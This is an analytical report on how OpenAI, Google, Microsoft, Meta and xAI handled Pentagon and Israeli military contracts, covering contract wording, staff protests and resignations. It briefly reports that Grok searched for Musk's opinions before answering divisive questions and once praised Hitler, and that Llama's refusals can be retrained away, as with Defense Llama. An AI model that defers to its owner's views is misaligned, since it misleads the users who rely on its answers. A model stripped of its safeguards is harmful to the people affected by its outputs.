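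Shoker's best example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms in which OpenAI's open-source models turned spoken commands into digital instructions. In February 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that this use would have to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker points out that whether it complies depends on how one reads the policy. The policy forbids the use if translating an order is part of helping to build or use a weapon, but allows it if the model counts as a separate tool, even though the drones may act on the order by killing someone. She is suspicious of companies that call such work non-offensive, since an autonomous weapon depends on many components besides the one that fires.

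She also noticed the word "direct" in OpenAI's red line on weapons. She expects the company to allow its models in an autonomous weapons system as long as it can say that another part of the system does the directing.

Shoker's years at OpenAI make her a well-informed critic, but she says she relies only on public reporting, and she doesn't describe any meeting where executives deliberately chose vague wording. Vague wording may also have more innocent causes. Staff may disagree and settle on words everyone can accept, or they may prefer a broad standard because they can't predict what customers will want. Kaplow's argument about rare and varied cases would support that preference.

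The history still fits Shoker's account better. OpenAI had one precise rule, the ban on military and warfare uses, and had to delete it before it could do this work. It could describe the Anduril partnership, the prototype contract and the drone trial as consistent with the vaguer policy that followed. The bought-data clause is an exception because it is fairly precise, but OpenAI added it only after the public complained. Employees have asked Shoker whether "lawful purposes" is enough protection, and she tells them it depends partly on whether they trust their leaders to respond well when something goes wrong.

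### The case for taking part

OpenAI argues that a company protects people better by working with the military under several kinds of safeguard than by refusing to work with it. Mulligan said usage policies alone "are not a guarantee of anything". She also criticised Anthropic for supplying models with reduced safeguards and then relying on its policy to prevent misuse. Barak thought people at Anthropic had expected too much from contract wording, because the Pentagon would always have some freedom to interpret it.

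The evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit largely supports them, since Anthropic's two limits depended almost entirely on the Pentagon's cooperation. If OpenAI can run and update classifiers on a classified network, it can enforce its limits in a way that Anthropic could not.

Altman also made an argument from democracy. He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives over a government that answers to voters, and said he feared AI companies that acted as if they were more powerful than the state. But he said he would be equally afraid of a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. His position is therefore closer to Amodei's than the argument suggests, since both think there are lawful things a company shouldn't help with.

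Altman also wanted the deal to calm the dispute. He said that if it led to de-escalation, OpenAI would look like geniuses, and if not, people would continue to call it "rushed and uncareful". The deal failed by that standard. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic the following week, although OpenAI had told the government that it opposed the designation. OpenAI had also asked the government to offer every lab the same terms, but Google later accepted weaker wording.

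Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, thinks OpenAI's decision made matters worse. He told Fortune that the companies could have "closed ranks" against the Pentagon but instead let it play them off against each other. Claude was then the only frontier model on classified networks, so the Pentagon would have found it much harder to hold out if OpenAI had also refused. But xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI couldn't be sure that Google would refuse. A joint refusal might only have delayed the Pentagon by months.

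By taking part, OpenAI obtained a written surveillance term, covering purchased data, that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic. The term was easier to obtain because the Pentagon had just dropped its only supplier of a frontier model for classified work and could hardly risk losing the replacement, and because the public was angry about this issue. On weapons, OpenAI's contract is weaker than its announcement, and the safeguards that might compensate are secret.

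### What has changed since March

No later amendment has become public. In July, OpenAI's statement of the terms still ended with the March update. OpenAI was one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, but it isn't clear whether these changed the February terms. In September, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that all three red lines were "reflected in our signed agreement".

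The two sides had not formally signed the March wording when Axios reported on it, and the contract that The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, so readers can't fully check the agreed terms. Altman and Michael agreed on stronger terms in a weekend. They or their successors could weaken those terms just as quickly, and they might not have to disclose the change because the contract is classified.

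## Google's 2026 classified agreement

Google signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 April 2026, two months after OpenAI, on terms that outside lawyers consider weaker than OpenAI's. In February, Google had left a contest to build software for drone swarms because of its own ethics review. That project had an obvious purpose, whereas the April agreement covers any lawful government purpose.

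### The drone swarm contest

The Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for technology that would let commanders direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. The Next Web describes the task as turning spoken words such as "left" into digital instructions for the drones. SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* quotes the Pentagon as wanting an interface that would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of such systems.

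Google entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, and the Pentagon picked its proposal to advance. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting the proposal, Google told the government it was withdrawing. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

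The withdrawal is the best evidence that Google's review process could still stop a military project a year after the company deleted its ban on weapons. Google withdrew two weeks before staff began petitioning over the Pentagon talks, and the press didn't report the withdrawal until late April, so public protest doesn't explain it. But Google had already submitted the proposal, so either the reviewers saw it late or someone changed their mind. Google also cited resources rather than tell its customer that it had an ethical objection, though stating the objection might have set a useful precedent.

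Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. Anthropic could argue that the drones are not fully autonomous because a person gives them spoken orders. Google therefore withdrew from work that Anthropic was willing to do, although Anthropic insisted on stricter contract terms.

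### The campaign inside Google

DeepMind employees heard at a January staff meeting that the company was "leaning more" into national security work. TechSpot, citing Business Insider, reports that Hassabis was comfortable with this and thought it made sense to support elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned, first objected to Google's work for the Department of Homeland Security. After shootings by federal immigration agents in January, he wrote to Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian asking Google to stop supplying the department. He says none of them replied. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in late February, Turner turned his attention to the Pentagon talks.

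Turner and a few friends organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed red lines on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner counts about 250 signatures. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* gives "over 100", perhaps from an earlier count. The New York Times reported that many signatories also opposed warrantless surveillance of foreigners but left this out of the petition to improve their chances. Turner now regrets the omission.

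Dean was a sensible person to ask, since he had just written on X that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment. On 9 March he and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI sought to file a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They acted in their personal capacities, so the brief didn't commit Google, which filed none of its own (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google*). Turner says he asked Dean to sign and was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from DeepMind.

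The brief seems to have worried the Pentagon. On 18 March the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018. A former official told the paper that the brief had added to these concerns, and that some in the administration feared Google might agree to a deal and then back out again. Turner thinks his efforts made the Pentagon more hesitant, which is plausible, but the officials were anonymous and he is inferring his own influence. The worry may also have hurt his cause, since a customer who expects staff to revolt has good reason to insist on a contract that gives the supplier no veto.

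Turner says senior managers kept telling him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo predicting that they would sign one, because of Google's large government business and its exposure to antitrust cases, but as far as he could tell it persuaded none of them. Transformer's account of the same assurances comes from one unnamed DeepMind researcher, who could be Turner himself, so he may be the only source for the claim. The managers may have believed what they said, or expected Google to get limits that it later failed to get.

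On 27 April more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that over 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. They asked for much more than the petition to Dean had. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, their main argument was that Google can't find out how the military uses its models on classified work, so it can only be sure of avoiding harm by refusing all such work. Such a refusal would be easy to check but would also rule out a great deal of harmless work. Turner signed the letter, though he would have chosen a different limit.

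Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The parties had presumably settled the terms before Pichai could consider the letter.

Employees learned of the agreement from news stories that colleagues shared in group chats. The closest Google came to announcing it was a note in a routine newsletter from Kent Walker, by then president of global affairs. According to Transformer, Walker endorsed what he described as the field's consensus on lawful uses of AI, but he left out the deal itself.

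### The reported terms

Google hasn't published the agreement. Most of what outsiders know comes from a source cited by The Information, a technology news site. GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* summarises another report, in which people with knowledge of the deal described its scope in nearly the same words. Google confirmed that it had amended its contract with the Pentagon and would provide API access. Reuters notes that classified networks handle work including mission planning and weapons targeting.

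The table compares the reported terms with those that OpenAI published.

| Subject | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | The system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | The system "should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control | The system will not "independently direct" them where existing rules require human control |
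| Safety filters | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request | OpenAI says it keeps control |
| Military decisions | Google has no right to control or veto lawful ones | No such clause published |

### Why "should not" doesn't bind

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who also analysed OpenAI's contract, pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not" or "will not", creates no obligation that Google could enforce. A company that sues over a contract has to show that the other side broke a promise. Here the two sides recorded a shared view that certain uses would be undesirable, but the Pentagon didn't promise to avoid them. If an officer used Gemini to profile a million Americans from data the government had bought, Google could cite the sentence, but the Pentagon could agree that the use was regrettable and still continue it.

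The same wording would have left gaps even as a firm promise. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told The Information that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to be involved between the choice of a target and the order to fire. It is also unclear whether the oversight phrase applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the wording allows mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight.

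Two other clauses further weaken Google's position. Under one, which Transformer quotes, Google has no power to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, so the company can't easily argue that the sentence on surveillance implies a right to object. Bullock reads the other, on filters, as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that keeps the Pentagon from doing something lawful. Some adjustment is reasonable, since a bomb disposal team needs a model that will discuss explosives, and Anthropic relaxed Claude Gov in a similar way. But on Bullock's reading, Google couldn't refuse a particular change, so it would have given up the model's refusals as a limit, along with any enforceable limit in the contract.

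A military lawyer might still treat the sentence as a reason for caution, and a court could use it to interpret an unclear passage elsewhere in the contract. It is also broader than OpenAI's clause on weapons, because it mentions target selection and doesn't depend on what other rules require, though OpenAI's clause is worded more firmly.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock agreed that Google's deal lacked even OpenAI's partial guarantee on surveillance, but warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee.

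### The reasons Google and Hassabis gave

In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". In a memo to staff the day after the signing, Walker said staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a Financial Times report quoted in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*.

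"Consensus" is an overstatement, since Anthropic had refused these terms and the government was punishing it for doing so. Nolan mentions two pragmatic arguments available to Google: OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar language, and refusing it could create serious legal and business risks. These probably explain the decision better than Walker's argument does, although Google may sincerely believe that argument too.

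Hassabis had defended Google's military work a year earlier, after the company deleted its list of prohibited uses. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). That April, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition that kept DeepMind's technology from armies. Hassabis said he hadn't, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and nobody could assume that democratic values would win, so Google needed to work with governments. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he added. He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

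The texts only partly support his claim. The 2018 principles did contain a balancing test of that kind, and the 2025 version still refers to international law. But the 2018 version also listed prohibited uses, which applied even to projects that passed the test, and the 2014 condition had no such test. In the same answer, he also told Perrigo that "we've updated things recently". His claim makes sense if "principles" means the general attitude behind the documents, but an employee can't hold the company to that.

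Hassabis's reasons also justify a much narrower contract than the one Google signed. He told Perrigo that Google's custom work would concentrate on fields where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and he named the same two to staff in January 2026. Google could have offered the Pentagon a model for those purposes. Hassabis contrasted such work with commodity technology, arguing that anyone can use a freely available model for anything. That is a fair argument against restricting weak models, but it applies less well to Gemini on a classified network, since the military wanted Gemini there partly because free models weren't as good.

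### Weighing harms without knowing the uses

Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, told the January meeting that the "north star" for judging defence partnerships was whether the benefits "substantially exceed the risks". Claw Times quotes the remark from a recording that Business Insider obtained. Reviewers could apply this test to the drone contest because the Pentagon had described what it wanted to build, but they can't apply it in the same way to a general model that the customer may use for any lawful purpose.

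Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose the military sends Gemini 10,000 requests a year, of which 9,900 are for office work and do one unit of good each, and 100 help to choose targets. Suppose also that "substantially" means three to one, and ignore any benefit from the targeting. The agreement passes if each targeting request does less than 33 units of harm on average (9,900 / 3 / 100). If 1,000 of the requests help to choose targets, the limit falls to 3 units (9,000 / 3 / 1,000). The answer depends on the number of targeting requests and the harm each does, but Google doesn't know either figure.

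Judging the whole agreement at once also lets good uses offset bad ones. A reviewer who judged each use separately could approve the office work and refuse the targeting, but under the agreement Google has to accept or reject them together.

Google could reply that makers of lorries and spreadsheets don't know what armies do with their products either. People use classified networks for different and more dangerous work than unclassified ones, so Google would be least able to predict the most harmful uses if it based its estimate on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform where Gemini had been running since December 2025. Google would also struggle to correct a bad estimate later, because the military is unlikely to tell it how a strike was planned.

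Discussing the drone contest, Turner argues that even if Google's reviewers always stop obvious weapons projects, an "any lawful use" deal means nobody brings them the next doubtful use to review.

### Why the 2018 protest worked and this one failed

TechSpot counts more than 4,600 signatures on the 2018 petition against Maven and at least 13 resignations. The letter to Pichai had just over 600 signatures when Google signed the deal. A week later it had around a thousand, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. Google's workforce was by then roughly twice as large as in 2018.

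One explanation is that staff could no longer organise as easily. Google had closed many of the internal forums they had used in 2018, and it had fired people who protested against Project Nimbus. The researcher told Nolan that some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter, because the company said nothing internally about the deal. He also thought employees were in a weaker position because AI was reducing the number of people companies needed.

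But some of Google's AI researchers had strong bargaining power. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports engineers' accounts of large retention bonuses. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Their colleagues attributed the wave of exits to aggressive recruiting, frustration at falling behind and the hope of getting rich when rival labs went public. Turner had recognised early that a few people like this mattered more than hundreds of ordinary engineers, so he concentrated on Dean. As far as outsiders know, nobody that senior threatened to leave over the contract.

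The other explanation is that Google had much more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018. That year it gave up a small contract, and the government didn't retaliate. By April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon try to shut Anthropic out of federal work, and it had a large cloud business with the government. It could also reason that refusing would achieve little, because OpenAI and xAI had already signed.

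The consequences of refusing probably mattered more to this decision than the closed mailing lists did. But Google had deleted its ban and fired the Nimbus protesters before Hegseth threatened anybody, so staff had been losing influence for some time. A protest as large as the one in 2018 might still have won better wording, as public anger did at OpenAI. Google's deal attracted much less attention, and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the lack of debate about it disappointing.

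### Three resignations

Turner left in June, after more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team. He says he might have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed the agreement.

René Mayrhofer, the director of Android platform security, announced his resignation the same month. Business Today (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that he titled his farewell note "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass" and called his departure "unavoidable" after the deal. He also complained that Google had quietly dropped its goal of becoming carbon neutral because of the energy its AI models use. Turner wrote that Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the agreement.

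Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through the electrical grid. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She wrote in her resignation letter that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society on balance, so better contract terms might not have persuaded her to stay.

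The BBC reported in October that staff besides these three had left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Some employees stayed and tried to form a union. The known resignations don't seem to have changed the agreement. On 1 May the Pentagon included Google among the eight companies in its wider set of agreements for classified networks, and no revision of Google's April terms has become public since.

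### Whether signatories of the 2018 pledge can stay

DeepMind, its founders and Dean promised in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons. Whether a signatory can keep that promise while working at Google depends on what counts as support.

If the pledge covers only work on the weapons themselves, nobody at Google is known to have broken it since the deal. The company left the drone contest, and the researcher who criticised the deal to Nolan thought current models were too large and slow to run on a drone. Hassabis told Axios in 2025 that he still opposed such weapons. But on this reading the pledge places almost no limits on people who build general models, and the word "support" adds little to "participate".

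Hardly anyone could keep the pledge if it covered any help, however indirect. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean left in August to start Discovery Loop, a research company with Google as an investor and cloud provider. On the strictest reading, even buying cloud services from Google would count as help because Google supplies the Pentagon, and the signatories can't have meant that.

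A more sensible reading is that signatories shouldn't help supply a customer who may well use their work in such weapons, unless they can prevent that use or at least find out about it. On this reading, a signatory could reasonably have stayed at Google before April, believing that the military didn't use Gemini this way and intending to leave if that changed. But under the agreement, Google can't veto such use and probably won't hear about it, so the signatory may never learn that it is happening.

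This is a bigger problem for executives than for a junior researcher, who had no say in the contract and may never have signed the pledge. An executive who signed the pledge could still stay at Google and remain consistent with it by stating publicly what would count as a breach and how Google would find out. Hassabis's 2025 remarks don't do this because he made them a year before the agreement.

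## Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google has little chance of learning what the military does with Gemini on a classified network. Microsoft learned more about one of its military customers, an Israeli intelligence unit, and cut off some of the unit's services in September 2025, but only after journalists told it where to look. Meta has even less control, because anyone can download its Llama models and run them privately. xAI accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause without any known objection.

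### The reports about Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the American NSA. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, one of the joint reports, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

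According to these sources, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and Azure allowed it to keep those of nearly everyone. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, while several said the system had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

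Microsoft replied that the meeting had concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended for ten minutes, and that the company hadn't known of any surveillance of civilians. The leaked documents don't disprove that the company was unaware. According to them, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were held on servers in the Netherlands, but they don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, and they apparently never state the project's ultimate purpose. One intelligence source thought Microsoft's managers in Israel could easily have guessed the purpose, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with the storage that Microsoft later disabled.

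### Two reviews with different results

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military that year, after the Associated Press reported that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. In May, the company acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the military during the war but said it had found no evidence that they had harmed anyone in Gaza (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again.

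| | May review | Covington review |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Had Microsoft's technology harmed people in Gaza, or had the ministry broken the terms of service? | Was a military unit using Azure to store calls from mass surveillance? |
| Investigators | Microsoft and an unnamed outside firm | Covington, with technical consultants |
| Evidence | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
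| Finding | No evidence of harm or of a breach | Evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report |

The Dutch storage presumably appeared in Microsoft's accounts in May too. But the May investigators were asking a broad question and relied partly on what employees chose to tell them, whereas Covington knew which unit, what kind of data and which country to check. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that its sources "had information we could not access".

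The company couldn't access that information because it considered the customer's files private and had decided not to open them. Its business records could show how much storage the ministry had bought and which AI services it used, but not whether the files contained phone calls, drone video or old payroll records. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) considers this a major gap. It is, but a cloud company would soon lose most of its customers if it read their files whenever a newspaper accused them of something.

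Microsoft therefore acted without proof of what the files contained. It disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used them within the terms. This is a practical way to handle a customer whose work a supplier can't inspect, because the customer knows what it has been doing. It works only if the supplier is willing to lose the business when the customer's answer is unsatisfactory.

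Microsoft could also act more easily than most companies that sell to the Pentagon. The data was on its own servers under what Microsoft (2025) called "a standard commercial relationship", with terms that prohibited mass surveillance. The Nimbus contract reportedly gives Google and Amazon much less freedom to cut off a customer. Microsoft admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines, so it would have had much less evidence if the unit had kept the recordings there.

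The cut-off probably didn't stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported on 25 September that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its decision (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*). Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not comment. Microsoft kept much of its business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work.

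### Protests and dismissals

Employees organised as No Azure for Apartheid had been demanding an end to this work for more than a year. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*, reported that Microsoft dismissed two members of the group after an unauthorised lunchtime event at headquarters. In April 2025 Microsoft dismissed two more employees after a protester interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division.

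In late August, protesters occupied Smith's office, and police arrested seven people. The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel* reports that two of the seven were current employees, whom Microsoft fired along with two others who had joined encampments on its campus. Microsoft said all four had seriously breached company policies and that the demonstrations had created safety concerns. These firings brought the total to at least eight in under a year.

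A company can reasonably object to people occupying an executive's office, whatever their cause. Other employees still learned from the dismissals that open protest was risky, and they had fewer official ways to raise a concern before the autumn of 2025.

The protests probably helped bring about the May review, which Microsoft described as a response to concerns from employees and the public. That review cleared the company. The protests don't seem to have directly caused the September decision, because Microsoft had hired Covington before the sit-in. Employees could make Microsoft investigate, but the investigators found something because of the leaked documents. Whoever leaked them has not been publicly identified, but may have had more influence than all the protesters.

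### The Sensitive Uses process

Microsoft has a formal review for risky AI, which it calls Sensitive Uses. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains that staff must refer a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause serious physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights

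A team of specialists in fields such as engineering, law and international relations then advises the project and sets requirements. A wider panel, which includes human rights experts, helps with difficult cases. Health projects made up the largest share in 2024. One was a tool that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report, and reviewers required a radiologist to approve each draft before it went into the patient's record.

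Transcribing and searching the phone calls of an entire population would clearly meet the human rights test. But the review process covers AI systems that Microsoft develops or deploys, and Unit 8200 mainly needed storage for its recordings. A storage contract might never have reached the reviewers, even if the customer later ran standard AI services on the data. Google's committee for custom AI work had much the same gap.

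In its published accounts of the case, Microsoft doesn't credit Sensitive Uses with discovering anything. It does mention that it reviews national security work before signing a contract, a process it has since decided to improve. Neither process is known to have led to an objection to the unit's project in the years before the Guardian's report.

Outside exposure therefore led Microsoft to cut off the customer. The written rules still mattered, because Microsoft could cite a term the customer had already accepted. Without that term, the same report might have led only to an argument about whether Microsoft was entitled to act.

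Sensitive Uses has since grown. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. About 30 percent came from people who build custom systems for customers, so the process covers some customer work. The total gives little indication of how often reviewers refused anything.

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft released its final account on 4 June 2026, according to the Guardian's report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* did not change the September findings. In it, Microsoft promised better reviews before national security contracts, new reviews when a project or a political situation changes, and more guidance for employees. Staff can also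 report concerns about how customers use the technology, anonymously if they wish, through the Trusted Technology Review portal.

Microsoft says it will give clearer guidance on security clearances. An employee in another country may hold a clearance from that country's government, which can forbid the employee to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. Employees could then know about a misuse and have no lawful way to report it to headquarters. Microsoft also says it will obey each country's clearance laws, so the problem may not have a complete solution.

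Microsoft may have had trouble of this kind in Israel. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the head of the Israeli subsidiary, was leaving after headquarters investigated whether local managers had been open about the ministry's use of Azure. Several governance managers had also left, and Microsoft France was temporarily running the office. The report relies largely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment. If the report is right, headquarters was relying partly on people who had reasons to withhold information from it.

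Microsoft didn't mention the departures in its June summary. Covington's own report remains unpublished, although the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft in May to release the findings. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data protection authority about the stored calls (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*), so the regulator may eventually learn more.

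The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes expected both sides to continue on a smaller scale, because defence units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

Microsoft's principle is less clear when applied to its American customer. Smith says the company has refused to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians "in every country around the world". But Microsoft was one of the eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to lawful use of their products on classified networks. The principle and the agreement could conflict over purchased data, and Microsoft hasn't explained which would take precedence.

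### Meta's exception for Llama

Meta releases its Llama models as open weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting Meta again. Llama's usage policy prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses.

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said this was unauthorised. Three days later Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced an exception to Meta's rules that let American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, use Llama. Meta soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to several European and Asian allies, NATO and EU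 institutions.

Clegg argued that America and its allies would be safer if their open models became the world standard, and cited uses such as planning logistics and tracing terrorist financing. The Chinese case also showed that the ban kept out American contractors, whose lawyers read licences, but not a foreign army that Meta couldn't sue effectively. The timing suggests that the case embarrassed Meta into making the exception, but Meta may have been planning it for months.

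A usage policy still has a little force after someone has downloaded the weights. Meta can end the licence of a company that breaks it, sue for damages, or refuse to cooperate on later models. But Meta has to find out about the breach first, and it has no logs to check. Reuters learned of the Chinese tool because the researchers had published papers about it, and an army that disclosed nothing would probably never be caught.

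Meta also can't rely on the model to refuse. Anyone who has the weights can train it further, as the data company Scale AI did to make Defense Llama, a version for military users. The Intercept reported in November 2024 that an advertisement for Defense Llama showed the chatbot recommending bombs for destroying a building. Weapons experts told the site that the advice was worthless. Meta had asked for responsible and ethical use, but its policy didn't ensure that the model was competent at military tasks.

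Open weights also benefit the military because Meta can't withdraw a model that is already running. This removes much of the Pentagon's worry about depending on a supplier, but also nearly all of the supplier's control. Meta would have more control over Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, because it kept the weights on its own servers. Meta was not among the eight companies in the May agreements, so its best-known military decision still concerns its open-weight models.

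### xAI and Elon Musk

xAI announced Grok for Government in July 2025, together with its Pentagon agreement. Less than a week earlier, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in September to question the award, citing those posts and Musk's recent work for the administration. The same month, the General Services Administration arranged for civilian agencies to buy Grok for 42 cents each.

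The military work then expanded quickly. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, and in January Hegseth announced at a SpaceX site in Texas that the model would also run on classified networks. Axios reported in late February that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier that month, joined the May agreements in xAI's place.

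xAI has published no detailed defence of these terms, so the arguments come mostly from people who share its position. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, took the Pentagon's side on elected leaders during the Anthropic dispute. He added that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians leaves someone to decide who is innocent, who is a civilian and what counts as targeting.

This is a good argument against vague contract terms. But laws contain vague words too, and the government's lawyers will usually interpret them. xAI also had a simpler reason to agree, since it had entered the market late and the Pentagon was about to need a replacement for Claude.

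Musk almost certainly had the final say. He controls a majority of the votes in SpaceX, and CNBC later reported, citing Nevada records, that xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. No outside review body is known to have examined the agreement. Its terms are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI kept any right to monitor or object.

Musk's own promises haven't limited xAI's military work either. He signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, yet Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI were competing in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, the one Google left. Musk could say, as Anthropic could, that a person commands the swarm.

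The "any lawful use" clause also doesn't make xAI a predictable supplier. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Trump, Musk said SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. The following month, Reuters reported that he had ordered staff to cut Starlink satellite coverage over part of Ukraine during a 2022 counteroffensive. SpaceX disputed the account.

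Musk might not be able to switch off a model already in place, but he could delay the next version or change how xAI trains it. In July 2025 users found Grok searching for Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects, and xAI said it had corrected this. The government told the courts that Anthropic might hide its moral judgements in a future Claude. It had at least as much reason to ask whose judgements would shape Grok, but it designated only Anthropic, which had put its limits in writing.

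## Proposals for a review body and a staff union at Google DeepMind

Musk can decide xAI's military work more or less alone. At Google DeepMind, employees tried twice in 2026 to reduce their leaders' control over such decisions. Alex Turner drafted contract standards and a plan for a review body in March, while Google was negotiating its classified agreement with the Pentagon. Staff in London have been seeking union recognition since the spring, partly so they can refuse some military work. Google adopted none of Turner's draft, and the London staff are still waiting to vote.

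### Turner's two standards

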